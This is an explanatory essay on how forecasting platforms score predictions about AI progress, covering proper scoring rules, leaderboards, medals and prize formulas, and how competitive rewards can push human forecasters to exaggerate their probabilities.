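# Incentives on forecasting platforms and the calibration of predictions about AI progress

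## How forecasts about AI are collected and scored

Forecasting platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to future events and receive a score or money once the outcome is known. Brier (1950) proposed the scoring method for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Research tournaments applied it to geopolitics in the 2010s, and AI has since become a regular subject. Platforms now publish probabilities for when a model will pass a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), when a lab will release its next model, and when machines will match people at most kinds of work. Journalists and policy researchers quote these numbers as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. The quality of this evidence depends partly on how forecasters are rewarded, because rewards can give them a reason to submit probabilities they don't believe.

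### One question, from posting to score

Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* is a typical AI forecasting question. Manifold is a website where users bet mostly play money. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original, very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private so that models cannot train on them. For the question to resolve Yes, Epoch had to report or acknowledge a score above 80% during 2025, on the full test, from a single run without human help. Another platform, Metaculus, ran a nearly identical question with a threshold of 85%, and 293 people forecast on it.

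Metaculus resolved its question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* as No. The best score was 2% when forecasts for the year began, and OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. At the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which is about half of what a Yes required.

Platforms score forecasts after a question resolves. On Manifold, a No resolution pays those who bet on No. Platforms that score probabilities directly compare each forecast with the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the event did not happen, and a forecaster gave it a 20% chance from January to June and a 5% chance from July on. Her squared error is 0.04 for the first half of the year and 0.0025 for the second, or about 0.02 on average. Lower scores are better, so she does better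 than a forecaster who stayed at 50% all year and scored 0.25.

A question's outcome can depend on its wording. Forecasters on the Metaculus question cited a result of 49%, well above Epoch's year-end figure. If the threshold had been 45%, the outcome would have depended on which source was used. Benchmarks also change while questions about them are open. The same forecasters cited a probable error rate of 10% among the problems as a reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision, dated 12 June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

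That revision complicates any question written earlier. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, which stood at 45% in April 2026, counts only the original benchmark, and its creator had to clarify in February that this excludes Tier 4, a later set of still harder problems. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98% on the revised Tier 4. That score doesn't resolve the Manifold question, but it leaves little doubt about the ability the question was meant to track. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered several tests up to September 2026. Metaculus resolved the part on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, at 91, but annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4, probably because of the revision, in which Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed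 7.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

One resolved question provides almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill. If one person gave a 20% chance that an AI system would score above 80% on FrontierMath and another gave 2%, the result would not prove either of them wrong. Comparing them requires many questions, and the usual measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen.

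Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether some model will pass some threshold by some deadline, and 30 resolve Yes. A forecaster who knows this base rate and answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which thresholds will be passed. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the questions, of which 18 resolve Yes, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 resolve Yes. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. This ability is called discrimination, and it is mostly what readers of forecasts about AI want.

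So a good score has to register both. The Brier score does. In the form that University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives, it is the mean squared error over N forecasts, with f the stated probability and o the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

It runs from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer every time. The forecaster who always says 30% gets 0.21, and the one who can discriminate gets 0.12. The arithmetic behind the gap is exact, because any Brier score splits into

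calibration error + base-rate uncertainty − discrimination.

The uncertainty term is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it. Both forecasters have zero calibration error. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the base rate and the event's frequency within each group of forecasts. It is zero for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second.

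Because the uncertainty term depends on the questions, Brier scores from different contests are hard to compare. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, by a blogger who enters many such contests, reports a score of 0.21 over 32 yes/no questions, which ranked 218th out of 4,557. The crowd's combined forecast scored 0.17. In another contest the same year, the same person scored 0.12 and the crowd about 0.07 because the questions were easier. Scoring scales also differ. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) describes a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 (0.09 for the Yes and 0.09 for the No) and the worst possible score is 2. All Brier scores below use the scale from 0 to 1 unless otherwise noted.

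The other common formula is the log score:

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

With the log score, higher is better, and the best possible value is 0. The log and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, but a Brier score of only 1. Metaculus builds all its scores on the log score, and therefore accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. For questions about a number or a date, it takes the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the true value.

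### Why the formula matters for honesty

A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, an 80% forecast scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the roll of a die, where the chance of a six is 1/6, or about 17%. Someone who honestly reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who reports 5% scores 0.80 and someone who reports 0% scores 0.83. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects to score qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so the best report is 0% if q is below 50% and 100% if q is above 50%.

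Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition of a rule without this defect. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when the report equals the belief, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. That the Brier score qualifies takes three lines to prove. With belief q and report p, the expected score is

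q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any report other than the honest one worsens the expected score. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero again gives p = q. In the die example, the honest forecast of 17% has an expected log score of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for the exaggerated forecast of 5%.

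The term (p − q)² also shows how slowly scores separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. If every event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 60% scores only 0.01 worse per question, on average, than one who says 70%, while the standard deviation of the difference on each question is about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions before the average gap is twice its standard error. Few people have answered 340 questions about AI that have resolved, and those questions are far from independent, since one strong model can raise the record on a dozen benchmarks in the same week. In its tournaments, Metaculus typically changes a question's weight when it finds the question highly correlated with others.

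Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both keep a forecast standing until the forecaster changes it, and average the score over the life of the question. But a question such as "will a model pass 80% before 2026?" can resolve Yes on any day and No only at the end. If only the days up to resolution counted, a forecaster could game the score by forecasting nearly 100% in the early months, when any resolution must be Yes, and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and entering zeros for the days after an early resolution. Zero is neutral because Metaculus rescales its log scores so that zero means level with a uniform guess (in its baseline score) or with the other forecasters (in its peer score). As a result, people who rightly foresaw a fast breakthrough get a disappointingly small score.

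### Which AI questions ever get an answer

Questions about the level of a benchmark on a fixed date are the easiest to score. They ask either whether the level will pass a threshold, like the one above, or for the number itself. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* drew only 22 forecasters, whose last combined estimate was 42.4%, close to the actual 40.7%. Good Judgment Open tends to use ranges. Its *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) concerned a competition on ARC-AGI-2 and ran from 18 July to 4 November 2025. The final crowd forecast gave a 54% probability to the correct range (20% to 30% accuracy) and 28% to the range just above it. The platform scores ordered answers like these with a variant of the Brier score that gives credit for near misses. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score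 as of 18 December 2026* (2026) covers Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, and specifies the dashboard and the hour at which the organisers will read off the answer.

Questions about release dates, such as whether a given lab will ship a given model by June, also resolve within weeks or months. They are unusual because the lab decides the outcome and some of its staff know the plan.

Questions about which company leads resolve on schedule, but they need rules for ties and for who counts as a contestant. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, the crowd gave OpenAI the highest probability, 29%, but the correct answer was "Another organization", which the crowd had given 28%.

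Questions about milestone dates can stay open for decades. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) concerns a test made of real software problems and can stay open until the end of 2061. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and can run until 2070. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so even a correct proof would not settle the question immediately.

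For human-level AI, the milestone that people care about most, the definition alone can shift the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

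Some questions are never resolved. In a 2025 survey, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 respondents whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the organisers could not resolve the question. Conditional questions also go unresolved when their condition is not met.

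Track records in AI forecasting come almost entirely from questions about benchmark levels, releases and rankings, while the most influential forecasts concern milestones that may be years away. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Excellent scores on forecasts of next year's benchmark results are some reason to trust a forecaster about 2035, but no scoring rule can determine how much. Platforms have had to look for other ways to reward forecasts about distant outcomes.

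### Who runs the platforms, and what they pay

Four broad arrangements are in use or on offer:

- Open platforms with leaderboards let anyone join, choose questions and climb a public ranking. Metaculus, which Metaculus (2026) describes as a public benefit corporation, works this way, and so does Good Judgment Open, run by Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of a research project on crowd forecasting.
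- Redesigned or abandoned rankings keep the open door but change what the ranking counts, as Metaculus did in late 2023 when it retired its old points, or do away with the public ranking altogether.
- Real-money markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, both private companies, let traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as the probability. Manifold has the same structure with mostly play money.
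- Invited paid panels consist of people whom an organiser selects for their record or expertise and pays for their work. Metaculus has its Pro Forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, convenes panels of experts and superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in the Good Judgment tournaments).

The sums forecasters earn vary widely. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the human entrants in a Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. An AI system took first place. One developer of a rival system had meanwhile turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

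All four can use proper scoring, or something close to it, in part of their process, but this doesn't guarantee that forecasters will report their true beliefs. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) distinguishes a platform's goal (accurate probabilities) from the formula it adopts and from the reward that forecasters actually pursue. The formula itself can be flawed, and the paper shows that Good Judgment Open's ranking score is not proper, even though it uses Brier scores. Even a flawless formula affects only the motives tied to the score, and people also care about coming first, their employer, their reputation, or what readers will do with the published number.

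A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score ensures honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares about nothing but her score. Suppose she also gains from publishing a higher probability, and a move from 0% to 100% is worth b on the Brier scale. If she believes the probability is q, she does best by publishing the p that minimises (p − q)² − bp, which is q + b/2. With b at 0.2, she overstates her belief by ten percentage points, which worsens her expected score by only 0.01.

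## The case for public scores and leaderboards

The more the forecaster in that example values her score, the less she overstates her belief. If her score comes to matter twice as much to her, b falls from 0.2 to 0.1 on the Brier scale, and she overstates by five percentage points instead of ten. Public scores can have this effect because they tie a forecaster's reputation to her accuracy. Metaculus relies on public scores, and so did the Good Judgment Project, the academic project that identified the first superforecasters and led to Good Judgment Inc.

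### Why keep score in public

Most predictions in public debate are never scored. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context. If the event doesn't happen, whoever predicted it can reply that it almost did, or that it still will. Someone who wrote in January 2025 that AI might soon master hard mathematics could claim to be right whatever the FrontierMath results were that December. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance that AI would score above 80% by then received a Brier score of 0.04 when that didn't happen, and no later explanation can change it.

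Tetlock and colleagues expect this to change how people argue. People can easily dismiss one loss, but each further loss adds to the pressure to reconsider, and those who know that a result is coming tend to make more careful claims. The researchers suggest that this may be why the project's forecasters were hardly more overconfident than weather forecasters. In an earlier study, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 political experts, who were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. He had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. The contrast suggests that publicity may help, but the two groups also differed in their training, questions and reasons for joining, so the comparison can't establish how much of the improvement came from publicity.

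Scoring also gives forecasters feedback. The project recalculated everyone's average Brier score each time a question closed. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, point out that meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who are all well calibrated in their own fields, get clear, repeated feedback. The project's forecasters were also fairly well calibrated, except that when they gave a probability of 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters can get repeated feedback from questions about next quarter's benchmark results, but not from a question about 2040.

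Status is also a cheap reward. The project paid $150 for the first year and $250 for the second to anyone who answered at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. The immediate reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard, which listed the top 10% in each experimental group. On average, people answered 48 questions in the first year, for about $3 each, and 65 in the second. Only 7% dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second. They were probably keen to begin with, since they had to take about two hours of tests before they could start.

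### Baseline and peer scores

Metaculus' old points combined accuracy relative to chance and accuracy relative to other people in a single number, with extra weights that depended on how many people had forecast. Few users could interpret the result. In November 2023 Metaculus introduced two separate scores. The baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. For a yes/no question it is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

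where p is the probability she gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. On a question with N possible answers the logarithm has base N, so an even spread over the answers still scores 0.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has an 80% chance of passing some benchmark threshold by June. If she reports 80%, she gets +68 for a Yes and −132 for a No, so she expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. Metaculus gives the figures for other reports:

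| Reported probability | Expected score | If the model passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +24 | +48 | −74 |
| 80% | +28 | +68 | −132 |
| 90% | +21 | +85 | −232 |
| 99% | −34 | +99 | −564 |

She loses 7 points on average if she exaggerates by ten percentage points, and 4 if she understates by ten. But if the model passes, the person who said 99% gets the best score, so a single result can make exaggeration look like skill.

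Baseline scores are easy to read, but like Brier scores they depend on the questions, so anyone can collect high ones by forecasting near-certainties. The peer score removes most of this advantage by comparing each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question:

peer score = 100 × (own ln p − average ln p of the other forecasters)

If three people gave an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30% and it happened, their log scores would be −0.22, −0.51 and −1.20. The first person's peer score would be 100 times the difference between −0.22 and the average of the other two log scores, or +63.4. The second person would get +20.3 and the third −83.7.

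Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If n forecasters have log scores that sum to S, a forecaster with log score s gets a peer score of 100 × (s − (S − s)/(n − 1)). Over all n forecasters, the first terms sum to S and the second terms sum to (nS − S)/(n − 1), which is also S, so the total is zero.

Subtracting other people's scores might seem to spoil the incentive for honesty, but it doesn't. A forecaster expects a peer score of

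100 × (her expected log score) − C

where C is 100 times the average log score she expects the others to get. C depends on their forecasts and on her belief, but not on what she reports. The honest report, which maximises her expected log score, therefore maximises her expected peer score too. The argument does assume that the others won't move their forecasts in response to hers. This is a safe assumption when hundreds of people have answered, and less safe when five have.

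Metaculus credits the idea to Nuño Sempere, a co-author of the critique of forecasting platforms described above. The peer score replaced a "relative score", which compared each person with the median of the other forecasts. Because the median is better than most individual forecasts, most people had negative relative scores, which demoralised many of them and put them off tournaments. The average peer score is zero by construction, so a forecaster who is slightly better than her peers can see this from her score.

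### From scores to rankings and medals

Turning a proper score into a ranking is harder than it looks. *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023) describes how Metaculus went about it. Ranking people by their average peer score, the obvious method, produced "winners" who had answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky.

Metaculus then tried admitting only people who had answered at least 30 questions. The winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Raising or lowering the threshold only brought different people to the top, who again had answered barely more than the minimum.

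If luck moves a typical peer score by 50 points on one question, it moves an average over 4 questions by 25 points, over 30 by about 9 and over 400 by 2.5. The most extreme averages, good and bad, will therefore belong to people with the shortest records allowed. A minimum number of questions also shuts out someone who misses it by one.

The solution was to pad short records with zeros, which keeps a lucky beginner from coming first without imposing a sharp cutoff. Anyone with fewer than 40 questions got enough imaginary ones, each with a peer score of 0, to bring the total to 40. A forecaster with three lucky questions at +60 then averages 180/40, or 4.5, while one with 40 real questions at +20 averages 20.

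Metaculus has since changed the rule. According to its *Medals FAQ*, rankings from 2024 on divide the sum of a forecaster's peer scores by her total coverage. Her coverage of a question is the share of its lifetime during which she had an active forecast, and her total coverage is the sum over all her questions. Total coverage below 30 counts as 30. The 40-question padding applies only to earlier periods.

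The change removed a penalty for joining a question late. Suppose a forecaster with an average of +20 over 40 fully covered questions joins another halfway through and does as well as usual. She earns +20 over the second half, which becomes +10 for the question because scores are averaged over the whole period. Under the old rule, her average fell to 19.8, and she would have ranked higher if she had skipped the question. The new rule divides her 810 points by her total coverage of 40.5, so her average stays at 20.

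This peer ranking is for people who answer fewer questions more carefully. A second ranking adds up baseline scores without averaging them, so it favours people who forecast on nearly every question, including those who just copy the crowd. Individual tournaments rank people by the sum of their peer scores and use a separate formula to divide prize money.

Metaculus gives gold medals to the top 1% in each ranking, silver to the next 1% and bronze to the next 3%. It chose 5% as the limit because some people in the top 10% of past rankings seemed to have been lucky or not to have tried very hard. It also considered medals for periods of three and six months, but those periods had so few questions that luck played too large a part. The percentages are based on everyone who made at least one forecast in the period, so a medal is probably somewhat easier for a regular user to win than "top 5%"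 suggests.

Metaculus gives medals for accurate forecasts, for comments that rank highly by upvotes, and for writing questions that attract many forecasters. It hopes people will put their medals on their CVs, which would give the scores some value outside the website.

### What the Good Judgment Project tested

The best evidence for this tradition comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. The Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and that it outperformed the other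 groups by 40%.

The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. In the first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. A 45-minute course on probability improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the year. Teams did best, followed by people who could see others' forecasts, and then by people who worked entirely alone. The random assignment makes these differences good evidence of cause and effect.

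After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams of "superforecasters". If their success had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. On the tournament's Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, they scored 0.25 on forecasts made in a question's first week, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with the same training. For forecasts made in the last week, the scores were 0.07 and 0.16. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

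Skill also persisted among people who never joined an elite team. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 forecasters and adjusted their scores for the difficulty of the questions they had chosen. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart on average. Separating these groups took far fewer than the 340 questions needed to tell a forecaster who says 60% from one who says 70%. Luck largely cancels out in a group of 100, and the best and worst differ by more than that pair did. Platforms can therefore use an early ranking to find a good group long before they can show that the person in third place is better than the person in thirtieth.

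The elite teams' results are harder to interpret because the project chose their members for their skill and also gave them a flattering title and unusually able teammates. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (2018), Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues separated the effect of joining from that of prior skill by comparing people who had just made the cut-off for an invitation with people who had just missed it, since the two groups were almost equally skilled. The invitation improved second-year accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), about half the gap between the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters in the other study. This supports the conclusion of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The comparison can't separate the effect of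 the teammates from that of the title, and Tetlock and colleagues were still asking how well these people would have done without the "super" label.

A small group of forecasters with good records can be more accurate than a large group without them. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two such groups on 136 questions from the tournament's final season. The combined forecast of 139 superforecasters in teams had a better Brier score than that of 430 ordinary forecasters in teams, 0.156 against 0.203 on the tournament's scale. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 15% better than the best formula for combining the larger crowd's, although that formula relied heavily on track records, giving the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of the median one.

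The whole advantage came from discrimination, since the two crowds' calibration errors were almost the same (0.009 and 0.008). Individually, superforecasters had been better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams (Mellers et al., 2014). But combining many forecasts probably corrects most of a crowd's calibration error, which leaves less for selection to improve. Using a platform's rankings to pick out good forecasters should therefore make its forecasts about AI sharper, but perhaps not better calibrated.

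### The effect of the leaderboard itself

An organiser could record everyone's accuracy privately, promote the best 2% and give their forecasts more weight. The case for a public leaderboard therefore rests on the further claim that people forecast better when others can see how they rank, and there is very little evidence for this.

The Good Judgment Project can't show whether leaderboards improve forecasts, because every group had one. Horowitz and colleagues argue that leaderboards helped teams because members could see which teammates had been accurate and listen to them more. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial that isolates the effect of a public leaderboard on probability forecasts.

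*The value of feedback in forecasting competitions* provides the closest evidence for public leaderboards. It describes an online contest in which a public leaderboard gave competitors instant feedback, and they could revise and resubmit their forecasts. Accuracy improved significantly. But seeing a score and trying again would help people even if the ranking were private, and forecasters on an open question about AI can't do this because they learn their score only after the question resolves.

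Some evidence also points in the other direction. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and …* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment on how much information people collect before making a decision. Seeing both their peers' strategies and results led people to gather less evidence when pay depended on doing better than others, but not when it didn't. The task was not forecasting, but Metaculus users are in a similar position. They compete for rank, and they can often see the crowd's forecast, read other people's reasoning and look up who has done well.

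## The case that rankings reward dishonest forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Leaderboards, medals and prizes reward scoring better than other people, which is a slightly different goal. Critics of rankings argue that this gives forecasters a reason to publish probabilities they don't believe, even when the scoring rule is proper.

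### Three forecasters and one prize

Suppose three people forecast whether a model will pass some benchmark threshold by June. All three believe the chance is 60%, and the one with the best Brier score wins the only prize. If they all report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each of them a one-third chance of winning. If one of them reports 61% instead, she has the best score whenever the answer is Yes, so her chance of winning rises to 60%. Reporting 100% would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40, but her chance of winning would still be 60%, because the prize depends only on who comes first.

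The other two can reason the same way. Each can report a higher number than the last until somebody reports 100%, and then a forecaster does better by switching to 0%. In one stable outcome, two people report 100% and win 30% of the time each, while the third reports 0% and wins 40% of the time. None of them can improve their chances by changing only their own forecast, and nobody reports the 60% that they all believe.

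In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for contests in which everyone shares a belief and cares only about winning. If there are more entrants than one divided by the probability of the least likely result (here 1/0.4, or 2.5), every stable set of fixed reports consists entirely of 0s and 100s. As the field grows, the share of entrants reporting 100% approaches the probability they all believe. With five entrants, three would report 100% and two would report 0%, so the average would be 60%. But Metaculus' crowd forecast is a median, which would be 100% in this case.

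The theorem applies to contests with few questions and many entrants. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The least likely combination has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, so the theorem applies only if there are more than 1,024 entrants.

Most forecasters presumably care about their score as well as their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who are each paid according to a proper score and also value beating the other. They typically do best by exaggerating their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. As a result, well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident to anyone who takes their numbers at face value. A reader can still get calibrated probabilities by correcting for the exaggeration, but the right correction depends on how competitive each forecaster is,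 which a platform can't observe.

The prize can be something other than money. Sempere and Lawsen point out that Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open, and that aiming for the top 2% is different from aiming for maximum accuracy. Professional forecasters also have reputations to build. In one model in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004), a winner-take-all contest leads them to publish forecasts that differ too much from one another. The paper also develops a rival theory in which they mainly want to convince the market that they are well informed, so the winner-take-all result need not hold for every professional.

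### How much a distorted forecast can gain

To measure the incentive, Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments of numerical questions, scored by the formula Metaculus used at the time. One entrant was a perfect predictor, who knew the exact distribution from which each answer would be drawn. The other 30 made errors of various sizes. Over five questions, the perfect predictor reached the top three only 13.46% of the time when forecasting honestly, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance.

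She did better when she deliberately distorted one forecast. When she moved its centre 50 units away from the truth, about two and a half times the typical standard deviation, and also changed its width, she reached the top three 16.2% of the time. With two distorted forecasts, the best result was 17.3%. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, so it has a random error of about half a percentage point. The gain from distorting one forecast is too large to be noise, but the extra gain from distorting a second could be noise. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker once a tournament had about ten questions.

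The pair also simulated a contest with ten yes/no questions and 35 entrants. Five skilled forecasters each took the question closest to 50% and moved their forecast at random to 0% or 100%. On such a question, an honest forecaster gets a Brier score of about 0.25 whatever happens, while each of these gamblers gets 0 or 1. Half the time a gambler gains 0.25 on every honest rival, and otherwise she loses 0.75, which probably ends her chance of a high rank. The gamblers reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled forecasters, some of whom were lucky, and then by skilled forecasters who exaggerated every answer a little. The honest skilled forecasters reached it least often.

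Adding more questions did not always give the best forecaster an advantage. In a simulation with 30 numerical questions and 100 entrants, the perfect predictor reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for forecasters whose distributions were centred slightly off the true value.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments in which nobody behaved strategically. Each had 100 yes/no questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, the better forecaster usually won. For example, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 about three-quarters of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

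His explanation uses 100 questions that each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25. Somebody who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected error of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Somebody who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected error of 29, with a standard deviation of 1.83. Among hundreds of such people, a few will score around 23 by luck. A forecaster who only wants to come first therefore has a reason to add random errors.

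The paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everybody's typical error by 15 points, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though less so than one might expect. He also assumed that people's errors are independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. His results are a reason to distrust a leaderboard's top-ranked forecaster, but a weaker objection to using the leaderboard to pick a large group. The Good Judgment Project's top 2% kept their lead the following year.

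### Do people really do this?

The clearest case comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, including an annual contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes an interview with Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five. This is the strategy the theory recommends. However, one winner can't show how common the practice is, and people who try it and lose are rarely interviewed.

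The Good Judgment Project's results are evidence against rankings having a large effect on honesty. Its forecasters competed on leaderboards and for superforecaster status, so if most of them had exaggerated to win, their forecasts should have been clearly overconfident. They weren't, except for the early forecasts of 100%. Those could have been gambles for rank, but ordinary overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

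The project also gave forecasters less reason to exaggerate than Kaggle did. It asked about world events over many months, and a place in the top 2% is easier to reach through skill than first place. The risk of exaggeration is probably greatest in contests with few questions, few prizes and entrants who know some game theory. At least the last of these conditions is common among people who forecast AI for fun.

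### Metaculus' squared prizes

Metaculus tries to avoid the problem by dividing its prize money among many people. Since March 2024, it has added up each forecaster's peer scores over a tournament, counting skipped questions as zero, and paid prizes in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which five people compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. One averages +40 per question, for a total of 1,200. An equally good forecaster who joined halfway through has 600, and a third, who averages +10, has 300. The other two have negative totals. The squares of the positive totals are 1,440,000, 360,000 and 90,000, so the prizes are $762, $190 and $48.

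Squaring was a compromise between the previous rule, under which one person sometimes took more than 90% of the money, and paying in proportion to total score, which would have spread it very thinly. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* reports that in past tournaments, squared peer scores would have given the best forecaster 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the old rule. The five criteria for the choice included simplicity, how much of the money went to the best forecasters and how much latecomers lost, but not honesty.

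Sylvain advises forecasters to report their honest beliefs in order to maximise their total score. That is correct, but the prize depends on the square of the total. If S is the total, then

expected value of S² = (expected value of S)² + variance of S

so a forecaster can raise her expected prize by making her total more variable. The zero payment for negative totals strengthens the incentive, because she loses nothing more by falling further below zero.

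Suppose a forecaster has 100 points with one question left, and she and everyone else believe the probability is 80%. If she reports 80%, her peer score on the question is 0 and her squared total stays at 10,000. If she reports 90%, she gains 12 points for a Yes and loses 69 for a No. This lowers her expected total by 4.4 points but raises her expected squared total to about 10,180. If she had 400 points, the same exaggeration would lower her expected squared total from 160,000 to about 157,500. Reporting 90% raises her expected squared total only if she has fewer than about 120 points.

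These figures assume that she gets only a small share of the money. Her own score also increases the sum of squares that Metaculus uses to divide the pool, which reverses the incentive for a clear leader. If her rivals' scores stay fixed, the prize rule rewards risk while her share is below a quarter, and caution above that. Even the best forecaster would have received only 21% on average, so most prize winners are in the range where the rule rewards risk.

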